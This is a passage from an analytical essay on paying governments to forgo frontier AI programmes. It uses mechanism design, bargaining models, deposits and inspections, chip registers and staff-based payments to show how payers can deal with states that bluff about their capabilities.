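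Stafford and Trager also show that sharing does not require either side to monitor the other perfectly. Cheating on the pact is therefore less of an obstacle, but the leader may still need to know how far behind the laggard was when they made the deal.

Many years of sharing could also leave the menu unable to separate serious states from bluffers. A bluffer that valued the package at 3 because it had no engineers might train some using what it received, or what its neighbours received and passed on. Once the package was worth 6 to such states, the payer would gain nothing from offering newcomers the same choice, and some former bluffers would be able to build the programmes they had once only claimed to have.

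## What is the best that any payment rule could achieve?

In the running example, the payer gains 3 on average if it can tell serious states from bluffers, nothing if it can only name a price, and 1.5 if it offers a menu of technology or cash. A more complex rule might do better, perhaps with several rounds of bargaining, sealed offers or a lottery. Mechanism design, the study of which rules lead parties with private information to a desired outcome, can put an upper limit on what any such rule can achieve, including rules nobody has thought of yet.

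### Testing every rule at once

The method depends on a result called the revelation principle. Take any bargaining procedure in which each side has chosen its best strategy. Suppose that each side instead tells a hypothetical broker in confidence what it knows, and the broker works out what each side would have done and carries out the result. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain that anyone who could gain by lying to the broker could also have gained by changing strategy in the original procedure. But each side's strategy there was already its best, so neither has a reason to lie. Therefore, whatever a procedure can achieve, a procedure in which honest reporting is each side's best strategy can achieve too.

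In the example, suppose that a state reporting a serious programme gets a deal with probability x. It must receive at least 10x on average, or it will stay away. A bluffer that made the same report would gain at least 9x, so it must gain at least as much by admitting the truth. The payer can't simply give a confessed bluffer 9x and ask for nothing in return, because a serious state would then pose as a bluffer, take the money and keep its programme. The payer has to demand restraint from both equally often and pay both 10x, so its average gain is at most

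½ × (16x − 10x) − ½ × 10x = −2x

No payment rule that relies only on cash and the state's own claims about its AI programme can do better than offering nothing. To do better, the payer needs either a benefit that bluffing states value less than states with real programmes do, or some evidence of whether the programme is real.

### When both sides hide their price

Unlike the payer in the example, a real payer would hide how much it was willing to spend. Myerson and Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. They assumed that the two valuations are independent, each could lie anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap. Both sides care only about their average gain, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a deal whenever the buyer values the object more than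 the seller does.

The state sells restraint and the payer buys it. Suppose that the state's reservation price (the least it would accept) and the payer's valuation (the most it would pay) are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The best possible procedure then produces a deal only when the payer's valuation is at least 5 above the state's reservation price. In one procedure that achieves this, each side submits a sealed price, and they settle halfway between the two if the payer's is higher. A state with a reservation price of 12 does best to ask for 13, and a payer with a valuation of 16 does best to offer about 12.3, so they make no deal, even though one would have produced a combined gain of 4. If the state's reservation price is 10 instead, it asks for about 11.7 and they settle at 12.

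This procedure misses 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gain, because the deals it misses are the least valuable. To secure every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to contribute about 3.3 on average, which is as much as all the deals together are worth to the two sides. That would make sense only if other countries also benefited from the restraint, as they well might with frontier AI.

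A cruder rule that lets the payer and the state trade only at a fixed price of 10 does nearly as well, achieving 75% of the possible gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median valuation.

The theorem has exceptions. In one that Myerson and Satterthwaite give, the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that the value each side places on an extra unit of money never changes, and find that a rule can then sometimes produce every worthwhile deal.

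Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to a state that exaggerates how much it values a real programme, but not to a state that is bluffing about having one. The theorem assumes that the buyer knows what the object is worth to him. A payer who may be facing a bluff does not know this, because restraint is worth 16 to the payer if the programme is real and 0 if it is not, and only the state knows which is true.

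### Hiding resolve and hiding strength

Because no court can hold a state to a contract, Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, ask what any procedure could achieve if each side can reject the final terms and fight. They find that the answer depends on what the two sides are hiding.

Suppose two states both know the odds of winning a war, but neither knows how much the other minds the costs of fighting. An arbitrator can then guarantee peace by giving each state a share of what they are disputing equal to its chance of winning, since war would leave both with less. But if peace is guaranteed, a more determined state cannot get better terms, because less determined states would imitate it with no risk of war to deter them. Fey and Ramsay prove that states can profit from their resolve only under procedures that sometimes end in war.

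Hidden strength is a harder problem. In 1973 Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but they did not know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Suppose two sides dispute $100 and war would cost each of them $10. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and two sides of equal strength each win half the time. A strong side that does not know its opponent's strength therefore has a 65% chance of winning, so war is worth $65 minus the $10 cost, or $55, to it. Weak sides would claim to be strong, so a procedure that always kept the peace would have to give each side $55. The total would be $110, which is $10 more than there is to divide. Such a procedure would be possible if an outsider contributed the missing $10, or if war cost each side at least $15.

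A government that exaggerates only how much it values its AI programme is like a state hiding its costs, because the payer faces the same programme if the talks fail. Exaggerating the programme's capability is like hiding strength, because its true capability determines what the payer would face. Lying about intentions is also like hiding strength. In Patell and Guest's game, only one state knows whether it would exploit a decisive advantage, but its rival would suffer the consequences. Since bluffers lie about capability or intentions, payment for restraint mostly resembles the harder case.

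### Collecting from those who do not buy

A state might also collect payments from several parties that fear one another. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) study a seller whose sale to one party would harm others. For example, the United States and Russia paid Ukraine although neither needed its weapons.

Suppose a state has trained a powerful model and could sell the weights to one of two rivals, A and B. The weights are worth 7 to A, and B would lose 12 if A had them. They are worth 5 to B, and A would lose 9 if B had them. The state threatens to sell to one rival if the other refuses to pay.

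| | Most that A will pay | Most that B will pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sells to A | 7 + 9 = 16 | 0 | 16 |
| State sells to B | 0 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 17 |
| State sells to neither | 9 | 12 | 21 |

The state earns most by keeping the weights, and both rivals end up as badly off as if the sale they feared had gone ahead. With full information, a seller earns most by not selling whenever every possible sale would harm others more than it would help the buyer.

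The seller can still charge for not selling when the buyers have private information. In one of Jehiel and colleagues' examples, two buyers have private valuations between 0 and 1, and each would suffer a harm, also between 0 and 1, if the other acquired the object. The seller sells only if a buyer values the object above 3/4, but charges each buyer at least 3/8. It earns about 1.11 on average. If neither buyer would be harmed by the other's acquisition, the seller could earn at most about 0.42.

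These results assume that the seller can commit to its threats. If A refuses to pay 9, the state is supposed to sell to B for 5. But if A then offers 6, the state would rather take that, and if A expects this, it will not pay 9. In *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, his lecture slides on the paper, Kodritsch (2011) calls the seller's commitment critical. The model also assumes a single object. A state that has promised not to sell its weights still has them, and could demand another payment next year.

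The rivals could defend themselves by agreeing that neither will buy or pay. But A could then get the weights for slightly less than 7, so the agreement would hold only with penalties or payments between the rivals.

A state with no working model could try the same scheme. Unlike a buyer, which can test the weights it receives, rivals that pay a state not to share its weights have nothing to test.

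### Checking claims and taking deposits

Suppose the payer can find out, at a cost, whether a state's programme is real. It asks every claimant for a deposit of 9 and checks half the claims at random. A bluffer gains 9 if nobody checks it and loses the deposit if somebody does, so on average it gains

½ × 9 − ½ × 9 = 0

and has no reason to apply. (A slightly larger deposit would settle the matter.) Serious states pass the check and get their deposits back. If each check costs 1, the payer expects

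0.5 × (6 − 0.5) = 2.75

That is nearly the 3 the payer would gain if it knew every state's type. A larger deposit D lets the payer check fewer claims, since it must check a share 9/(9 + D) of them.

| Deposit the payer can actually collect | Share of claims it must check | Payer's gain if a check costs 1 | Payer's gain if a check costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.63 | 1.13 |
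| 9 | 50% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 81 | 10% | 2.95 | 2.75 |

Being unable to collect a deposit therefore matters little when checks are easy, because the payer can check everyone before paying. It matters much more when a check takes months of inspection. If a bluffer expects a two-in-three chance of getting away with not handing over its deposit, a deposit of 9 deters it no more than a deposit of 3 that is certain to be collected.

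A state may also claim that it cannot afford the deposit. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* concludes that the fine for hiding wealth should equal the fine for the original offence divided by the chance of an audit. If the original fine is 9 and the chance of an audit is one half, the fine for hiding wealth is 18, which a government that refuses to pay 9 is unlikely to pay.

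The payer can replace the deposit with a reward for passing. Suppose it checks half the claims, pays 19 to a state that passes and 1 to a state it does not check. A serious state still gets 10 on average, and a bluffer gets at most 1. But a serious state that learns it was not checked would then have to give up a programme worth 10 in return for 1. It would walk away, which Fey and Ramsay assume states can do.

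#### Mistakes in the check

If the check misses one bluffer in five, the payer has to check 62.5% of claims instead of half, and its gain falls only slightly, to about 2.69. If the check misses more than half of bluffers, even checking every claim will not deter them unless the deposit is larger than 9.

False alarms reduce the payer's gain. If the check wrongly fails one serious state in ten, each serious state has about a 5% chance of losing its deposit and will want about 0.5 more in payment to take part. The payer's gain then falls to about 2.6 if it keeps the forfeited deposits and about 2.4 if they go to someone else. Giving them to someone else might still be wiser, since a payer that keeps them has a reason to find fault. Larger deposits make false alarms more costly. With a deposit of 81, the payer checks only one claim in ten, but a serious state's expected loss nearly doubles.

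These figures assume that the check is equally likely to miss any bluffer. But a capable state that never meant to build frontier AI may know that it will pass, because it has real engineers and machines to show. Suppose half of all claimants are serious, a quarter are capable bluffers that always pass, and a quarter are incapable ones that the deposit deters. The payer then expects

0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.125

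So nearly all the benefit of checking disappears unless inspectors can find evidence of intentions, such as budgets and orders that predate the offer.

The payer also has to keep checking after the scheme has begun to work. Once the deposit has driven the bluffers away, every check finds a serious state and looks like a waste of money, but if the payer stops checking, the bluffers will return. Paying an independent inspectorate in advance would make it harder for the payer to stop the checks.

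### Building up before the talks begin

A check also cannot protect the payer from a state that builds a real programme to be paid for stopping it, as factories made extra waste gas to earn credits. Inspectors would pass the programme because it is real.

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies the same incentive in preparations for war. Two sides first decide secretly whether to arm, and then either divide a prize or fight over it. Direct talks make war less likely between sides that have already armed. But this lower risk also makes arming more attractive, and in the model so many more states arm that war becomes more common overall.

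Suppose, for example, that war destroys a fifth of the prize, an armed side beats an unarmed one 90% of the time, and arming costs 16% of the prize. The model then gives these results:

| | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 60% | 36% |
| Direct talks (one possible outcome) | 65% | 39% |
| Confidential mediation | 55% | 27% |

Without talks, each side arms 60% of the time and two armed sides always fight, so an armed side has a 60% chance of war. If talks reduced that risk while arming stayed at 60%, both sides would always want to arm. Arming therefore rises until an armed side again has a 60% chance of war. If each side then arms 65% of the time, the overall chance of war is 65% of 60%, or 39%.

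Each side tells the mediator privately whether it has armed, and the mediator does better if the terms it proposes don't always reveal that one side is weak. A weak side then sometimes gets half the prize from a strong opponent, which makes staying unarmed more attractive. The mediator must also sometimes abandon the talks when a side claims to be strong, or weak sides would lie.

A confidential mediator might learn how advanced an AI programme was and propose a payment without telling the payer everything it learned. This could help when a state hides how capable its programme is, but probably not when it hides how much it wants to keep the programme. Meirowitz and colleagues note that this kind of mediation adds nothing to direct talks when each side is hiding only its own costs.

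The results depend on arming being secret. Large data centres are fairly visible, so AI programmes may only partly fit the model. The model still gives a payer reason to judge a rule by the programmes states build in anticipation of it, as well as by the claims they make.

### Who would enforce the rules?

A tax authority can enforce a fine, but states have no recognised authority above them. Meirowitz and colleagues point to the World Trade Organization, which received 427 disputes between 1995 and 2011 but relies on individual member states to enforce its rulings. A deposit partly avoids this problem if a third country holds it from the start. The payer and the claimant would both have to trust that country to judge a failed check fairly.

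A deposit large enough at signing may later become too small. Finke observes that states' incentives when they sign may be sensitive to the capability gap between the leader and its closest rival. If that gap narrows, breaking the agreement may become worth far more than the deposit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that agreements relying only on verification could become unstable if states thought a sudden defection was plausible.

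The timing of monitors' reports also matters. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two governments each choose between pausing and advancing their AI programmes. Both would rather pause together than race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. In the model, no one can punish a late breakout, so monitors have to report a violation while the other side can still respond. If the report came too late, a forfeited deposit would do little to make up for the payer's lost chance to respond.

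Paying in instalments can partly replace a deposit. Suppose the payer spreads its 10 over five years and has an even chance each year of discovering a bluff before paying that year's instalment. A bluffer then collects about one instalment of 2 on average and gains about 1.7. It would gain 4.5 if the payer had only a single even chance of discovering the bluff before paying the full 10. Instalments alone never make bluffing unprofitable, because a bluffer without a deposit has nothing to lose by applying. But they reduce the deposit needed for deterrence from 9 to 1.8, which would be easier for a poor state to provide and for a third country to collect.

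The serious state bears more risk under this arrangement, because the payer may cut the later instalments once the programme has decayed. A state that secretly resumes work in the fifth year risks losing only the last instalment. The payer could reassure the serious state by giving the whole 10 at the start to the third country, which would release it in stages. To make resuming work late riskier, the payer could hold back a larger share for the end.

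## Can payment be tied to chips, electricity and people?

A payer that doubts what states say about their plans could pay only for things it can count. A state would get money for handing over AI chips, for example, but nothing for announcing a national AI model. The payer would need to know what the state owned and how much that revealed about its ability to build frontier AI, but would not have to judge whether the government was sincere.

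Scher and colleagues' plan for locating chips includes a small version of this. A government could buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them to a monitored site. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repaired them for use elsewhere. They suggest these offers for collecting chips within a government's own country, but a coalition could make similar offers to other governments.

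### Who could count the chips?

Chips are the easiest of these assets to count, because so few companies make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having the main producers register their factories with a central verifier. *Ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes an international non-profit to keep a register of chips and their owners.

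The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how a register might work. Within 120 days, each party would list every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The list would give the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The connections matter because frontier training needs thousands of chips working together, so a warehouse of unconnected chips is weaker evidence of a programme. Each party would update its list at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to their destination, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

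No such register exists. Tao Burga, a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says that the US export-control agency has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first sale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That figure is very uncertain because researchers have to guess what share of the smuggling is discovered. A count of China's chips could therefore be wrong by hundreds of thousands, though the error should be much smaller for a country with a few well-known data centres.

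Tavenner was interviewing Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had studied ways to check where exported chips are. He and his colleagues judged only two accurate and secure enough. One is to send inspectors. The other is to time a signal between the chip and trusted servers, which shows the maximum distance the chip could be from them. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also favours signal timing, and predicts that it would work better alongside a central register.

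The US Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act. A March 2026 version of the bill, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the government up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept periodic audits as one alternative to signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia had privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

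Other governments may not welcome American chips that report their location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts that in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely. An international scheme may have to rely on inspectors instead.

Nuclear inspectors have done similar work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that nearly all states had agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures. An earlier system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A payer that buys chips has a simpler task than nuclear inspectors did, at least at first, because a state that wants the money will offer its chips.

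Establishing what chips are doing is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of chips over several months. Three rely, respectively, on security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. All three need substantial development before states could depend on them. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would perform. A payer could therefore buy chips some years before it could safely pay a state to keep its chips and use them only for permitted work.

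### Electricity as a check

Satellites can detect the substations and transmission lines that serve a large data centre, as well as the heat it gives off. Scher and colleagues note that one H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A 100 MW site could therefore run at most about 143,000 of them, even if it used no power for cooling.

This sets an upper limit on what a state can have installed. The limit depends on the type of chip, because newer models do more work per watt. A power line shows only what a site could draw, and aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar lines. The utility's electricity records would narrow the estimate, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to share these more readily than other intelligence.

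Electricity would be a poor basis for payment, because a power supply is useful to almost anyone. Suppose a bluffer spends 5 on a substation that will still be worth 4 to its factories afterwards, for a net cost of 1. If the payer gives 10 for accepting restraint at any site with enough power, the bluffer gains 8 after subtracting that cost and its reservation price of 1.

### What could a state build with its chips?

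A chip count can rule out some claims. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly the frontier in 2024, would take about four months on 10,000 H100-equivalents and 32 years on 100. A government with 100 chips and no way to get more is therefore not close to building a frontier model, even if it claims to be.

It is less clear what a state with enough chips would achieve. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Differences in training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning at the frontier, but only 32% across all 809 models. Some developers consistently got more from the same computing power, and efficiency also varied widely among models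 from the same company. After allowing for release date, a model near the top of the range used its computing power 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom.

These results support paying for chips if the aim is to keep a state away from the frontier, which seems to require enormous computing power. They give less support to paying for each chip in a small programme, since two states with the same cluster could produce very different models. Mertens and colleagues measured the computing power developers used in training, which can be far less than they own. A state may use its chips to answer customers' questions all day, so a chip count shows how much it could train but is weak evidence of how much it will.

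### Buying a cluster in order to sell it

Suppose the payer offers 10 to any state that accepts restraint and surrenders a computing cluster of a certain size. A serious state already has a cluster, and the 10 is enough to make up for losing both the programme and the machines. A bluffer has no cluster, but it can buy one. If the cluster costs k, the bluffer gains

10 − 1 − k = 9 − k

and so it will assemble one whenever it costs less than 9. At a cost of 6, for example, it gains 3.

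The rule therefore deters bluffers only if the hardware costs at least nine-tenths of what a serious state wants for the whole programme. A government that wants frontier AI for its security or independence probably values the programme at far more than the price of the chips, and a bluffer can earn more as that difference grows. Hardware also gets cheaper. If a qualifying cluster costs 12 today and the price falls by 30% a year, it will cost 8.4 next year, and a scheme that kept bluffers out at first will start to attract them.

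A payer that buys chips gets something even from a bluffer. If it can put the surrendered chips to safe use and they are worth 4 to it, it loses 6 on a bluffer and gains 10 from a serious state. If it is equally likely to meet either, it gains 2 on average, whereas it lost 2 when it paid 10 for promises alone. This advantage disappears if the payer destroys the chips, and if the payer sells them, it has to make sure that the next bluffer does not buy them.

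#### Setting an earlier date

The payer could pay only for chips that a state owned on a date before anyone knew about the offer. A bluffer that believed this rule would have no reason to buy a cluster afterwards, because it would receive no payment for those chips.

The bluffer may not believe that the payer will keep to the date, since governments sometimes give way, as Colombia's did over cash for coca farmers. Suppose the bluffer buys a cluster for 6 and can resell it for 4. It loses 2 if the payer keeps to the date and gains 3 if the payer gives way, so it should buy if it thinks the payer is more than 40% likely to give way. If it could run the cluster commercially and lose only 0.5, that threshold would fall to 14%. Governments that can find paying customers for their chips are therefore the hardest to deter with a date.

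Somebody also has to establish what each state owned on that date. Scher and colleagues suggest collecting several years of sales records from the companies that make chips and servers. Smuggled chips may not appear in those records under the right country. Accepting them would reward smuggling, but they would stay where they are if the payer refused them.

Chips typically last only a few years, so a baseline set on a fixed date soon covers chips that the state would have scrapped anyway and, if its programme was serious, replaced with better ones. A payer that wants lasting restraint therefore has to limit new purchases as well as collect old chips. It must also avoid announcing a second round of payments, since states would then stock up before the next count.

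#### Making chips harder to buy

Raising the cost of a cluster from 6 to 9 or more removes the bluffer's profit even without a dated baseline. Chip shortages and export controls would both do this. The draft treaty would usually deny chips to states that had not joined, so a bluffer outside it could not easily assemble a cluster to bargain with.

American policy both restricts and promotes AI exports. In March 2026 the Trump administration was drafting rules that would require government approval for nearly every export of AI chips, with tiers of scrutiny based on shipment size, according to The Daily Perspective's *Washington locks down AI chips with sweeping global licensing regime* (2026). That month it also invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).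 A government that wants to sell chips abroad may not look closely at why a customer wants them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a growing grey market and better algorithms have already weakened the controls, and that buyers will get round any single point of control.

Effective controls would also reduce the need to pay. If a state cannot get enough chips for frontier training, the payer can hold it back by continuing to deny it chips. It would then make most sense to pay states that already own large clusters, or that can make their own chips, as China increasingly can.

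### Paying for people

Frontier AI also needs skilled staff, and a payer might offer money for moving them to other work. The payer would first have to decide whom to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The head of an Amazon research lab said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model. At the other extreme, millions or tens of millions of people have some basic technical knowledge of AI.

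Team size is a weak guide to capability. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, had 199 authors, while the report on Google's Gemini 1.5 listed 1,135 contributors. Employers, publications and interviews can establish that a person worked on a model, but they are less useful for showing whether the project would have failed without that person.

A state cannot use chips it has handed over to the payer, but a researcher who loses a job in one country can take another abroad. The payer might then have paid one state to supply another with staff, or might pay two states in turn for the same person.

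The United States has tried tying payment to people. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared its weapons scientists would sell their skills to other countries. In 1994 the US Department of Energy (DOE) started a programme that added to the scientists' salaries while they did civilian work. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the programme in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) and found complete payment records for 97 projects.

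| Participants in the 97 projects | Number | Share of participants | Amount received |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,453 | 100% | $25.1 million |
| Claimed no weapons experience | 3,472 | 54% | $10.1 million |
| Born in 1970 or later | 972 | 15% | $3.6 million |

The last two groups may overlap. GAO regarded people born in 1970 or later as too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons programmes.

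The participants in the 54% did not claim any weapons experience on their payment forms, and the programme paid them anyway, so the figure does not measure lying. The programme's guidance required at least 60% of the people on each project to have relevant Soviet-era experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. The auditors did not choose the projects at random, so the share for the whole programme may have been different.

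Nobody knows how many of the other 46% exaggerated. They described their own backgrounds, and their institute's director and the ministry above it certified the descriptions. The Russian government refused to supply résumés. Staff also changed after approval. One project was proposed with 27 people but eventually paid 152, and GAO found no sign that DOE had reviewed the additional ones.

Secrecy may have led some weapons scientists to understate their experience. Defence auditors concluded that 90% of the participants in one project had no weapons experience, but officials at the American laboratory in charge said the participants had been told not to discuss it. GAO was unconvinced, because the project leader and other scientists had been free to declare their backgrounds when they applied for payment.

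Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the programme's money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. This resembles buying a cluster in order to be paid for it, although the institutes may just have wanted to survive. Some American laboratory officials defended paying younger staff by saying that older colleagues could pass on their weapons knowledge to them. DOE agreed with most of GAO's recommendations but rejected the call to reassess whether it still needed the programme.

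A salary does not guarantee restraint either. An earlier GAO review found that some of the scientists had continued to help weapons programmes in Russia and elsewhere, according to Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

An AI scheme could avoid some of these mistakes. The payer could use employment records from before the offer to list researchers by name, then pay them directly for as long as they did other work. AI researchers publish more than Soviet bomb designers did, so their backgrounds should be easier to check. But hiring a few well-known researchers would make a government look much stronger than it was, and a payer that counted only famous people would miss the engineers who keep a large training run going.

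### What the count leaves out

A state that owns no chips can train a large model by renting computing power abroad, but it would earn nothing from a scheme that bought chips. The host country might meanwhile ask for payment to restrict chips that only its foreign tenants use. A register would need to record who uses each cluster as well as where it is, and the payer would have to decide which of the two states to pay.

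Better algorithms let the same number of chips do more. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a state that surrendered nine-tenths of its chips could regain its original capability in about two years without buying more. Progress can be faster for small models. Mertens and colleagues found that the least computing power any major developer had used to reach a modest test score fell 50-fold over the period they studied. By the time a state regains its original capability, the frontier will probably have moved on, so a payer that only wants to keep the state from leading may not mind. But a payer that fears a particular dangerous capability will have to keep lowering the number of chips it allows.

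Open-weight models cause a different problem because anyone can download and run them, so a state that surrenders one can download it again. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using the models already released, so their draft limits further training of them. A payer should likewise pay only for restraint on capabilities beyond those freely available. Otherwise a bluffing state could adapt a public model and present it as the first product of a national programme.

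Chips are also weak evidence of intent, though how weak depends on what the payer asks for. Suppose a government owns a cluster that earns 8 from ordinary commercial work and never intended to train a frontier model. If the payer offers 10 and takes the cluster away, the government gives up 8 on top of its reservation price of 1, so it gains only 1. If the payer lets it keep the cluster and only forbids frontier training, the government gains 9.

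Surrendering chips is therefore the better test of whether a state is serious, but it means losing the useful work those chips could do. Supervised use, as in the draft treaty, avoids that loss and makes an agreement much easier to join, but owning chips is then weaker evidence of what a state has given up.

### What about states that never built anything?

Suppose two neighbouring governments each considered buying a large cluster five years ago. One bought it, and the payer now offers that government a payment of 10. The other declined because it decided that frontier AI was too dangerous, and it gets nothing. This seems unfair, and it encourages other governments to build clusters before they negotiate.

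Paying only states with AI programmes is reasonable if the offer is a surprise and will never be repeated, because the payer wants to change future behaviour and a cautious state was not going to build anyway. If governments expect more offers, the cautious state may start buying chips to qualify for the next one. The payer cannot simply reward past caution, because a state that chose not to build looks the same as one that could never have built.

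It could instead set payments by a formula based on population or national income, which a government cannot easily inflate to get more money. Norway's generous baseline for Guyana had a similar purpose. A formula would treat the two neighbours alike. It would also pay many states that would never have built frontier AI, and it might offer too little to a small country with a large programme.

Non-cash benefits may be a cheaper solution. If every member could buy chips for supervised use, as under the draft treaty, the cautious neighbour would benefit as soon as it wanted chips for its hospitals, without first building a frontier programme.

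## Does offering every state the same terms stop the bluffing?

A payer that negotiates with each state separately can try to pay each one only what it needs. That gives every state a reason to seem to need more, as North Korea did when it asked for a billion dollars a year. The payer could instead publish one non-negotiable benefit for every state that signs. A government that exaggerated its programme would then get the same benefit as one that didn't.

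Offering every state the same terms removes the reward for exaggeration, but states that would have bluffed can still take the offer. A state that would accept restraint for a payment of 1 gains from any offer above 1, and it no longer has to lie to get it. The payer may still buy a lot of restraint from states that had little to give up.

### What equal terms cost

Suppose ten states could sign: one serious state with a reservation price of 10, and nine bluffers with a reservation price of 1 each, as before. Paying every state 10 costs 100 and buys restraint worth 16. Offering every state 1 attracts only the bluffers.

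Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why uniform terms are expensive. Every member receives the same benefit, so it has to be large enough for the member that needs the most to comply. Separate deals avoid this waste but require a negotiation with each state. If three states need 2, 5 and 12, for example, a uniform payment costs 36 and separate payments cost 19. But the payer saves that money only if it knows what each state needs, because otherwise all three will claim to need 12.

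Equal terms are much cheaper if many states can use the same benefit at once. Suppose a set of medical and scientific AI tools costs the payer 12 to develop, however many states join, and is worth 10 to each member. That is just enough for the serious state to sign, so the payer gains 4. The bluffers sign too, but they add nothing to the payer's costs, so it doesn't need to identify them.

| Offer to all ten states | Who joins | Cost to the payer | Payer's gain |
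|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in cash | Everyone | 100 | −84 |
| 1 in cash | The nine bluffers | 9 | −9 |
| Shared tools worth 10 to each | Everyone | 12 | 4 |
| The same tools, if each bluffer adds 1 in running costs | Everyone | 21 | −5 |

With a shared benefit, the payer needs to know how many serious states there are, but not what share of the members they make up. A second serious state would raise the payer's gain from 4 to 20, and a hundred more bluffers would not reduce it. If there might be no serious state, the payer should go ahead only if it is at least 75% sure that there is one (12/16).

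The last row of the table shows how easily this gain could be lost. Running costs above about 0.44 per bluffer would cancel the gain of 4, and AI services need chips and electricity for every user. The payer must also be able to withhold the tools from states that don't sign. Otherwise, states could get them without accepting restraint.

### Making a refusal believable

A payer that has announced one price may still give way when a frightening claimant asks for more. Schelling, the economist behind the idea of tied hands, also pointed out that it helps a negotiator to have other negotiations to protect. A union that bargains with many employers can convincingly tell each one that any concession would weaken its position with the others.

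Some companies create this effect by contract. A seller that agrees to a most-favoured-customer clause promises existing customers any lower price it later gives someone else. The clause makes the seller a tougher negotiator, because one discount now costs it money on many sales. A payer could similarly promise early signatories that it would match any higher payment it later gave another state.

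Suppose nine states have signed for a membership grant of 1 each, and a tenth demands 10. Without a clause, the payer should agree if it is more than 62.5% sure that the tenth state is serious, so that state has a reason to work on the payer's estimate. With the clause, the payer would owe another 9 to each of the nine members, and agreeing would cost it

10 + 9 × 9 = 91

The payer should then refuse even if it is certain that the tenth state is serious. A bluffer can work this out, so it has no reason to exaggerate its programme. But the clause also prevents a deal with a combined gain of 6. Even one earlier member would be enough to prevent it, since the payer would spend 19 to gain 16.

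The payer might evade its own clause by giving the tenth state something the clause did not cover, such as a defence treaty or a favourable trade deal. The earlier members would have reason to watch for this, though they might struggle to prove that the payer had agreed to either in exchange for AI restraint.

### How trade rules discourage false demands

Trade negotiators have long used equal treatment. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization's rules, a government that cuts a tariff for one member normally has to cut it for all. A second principle, reciprocity, requires members to balance the market access they give with the access they get.

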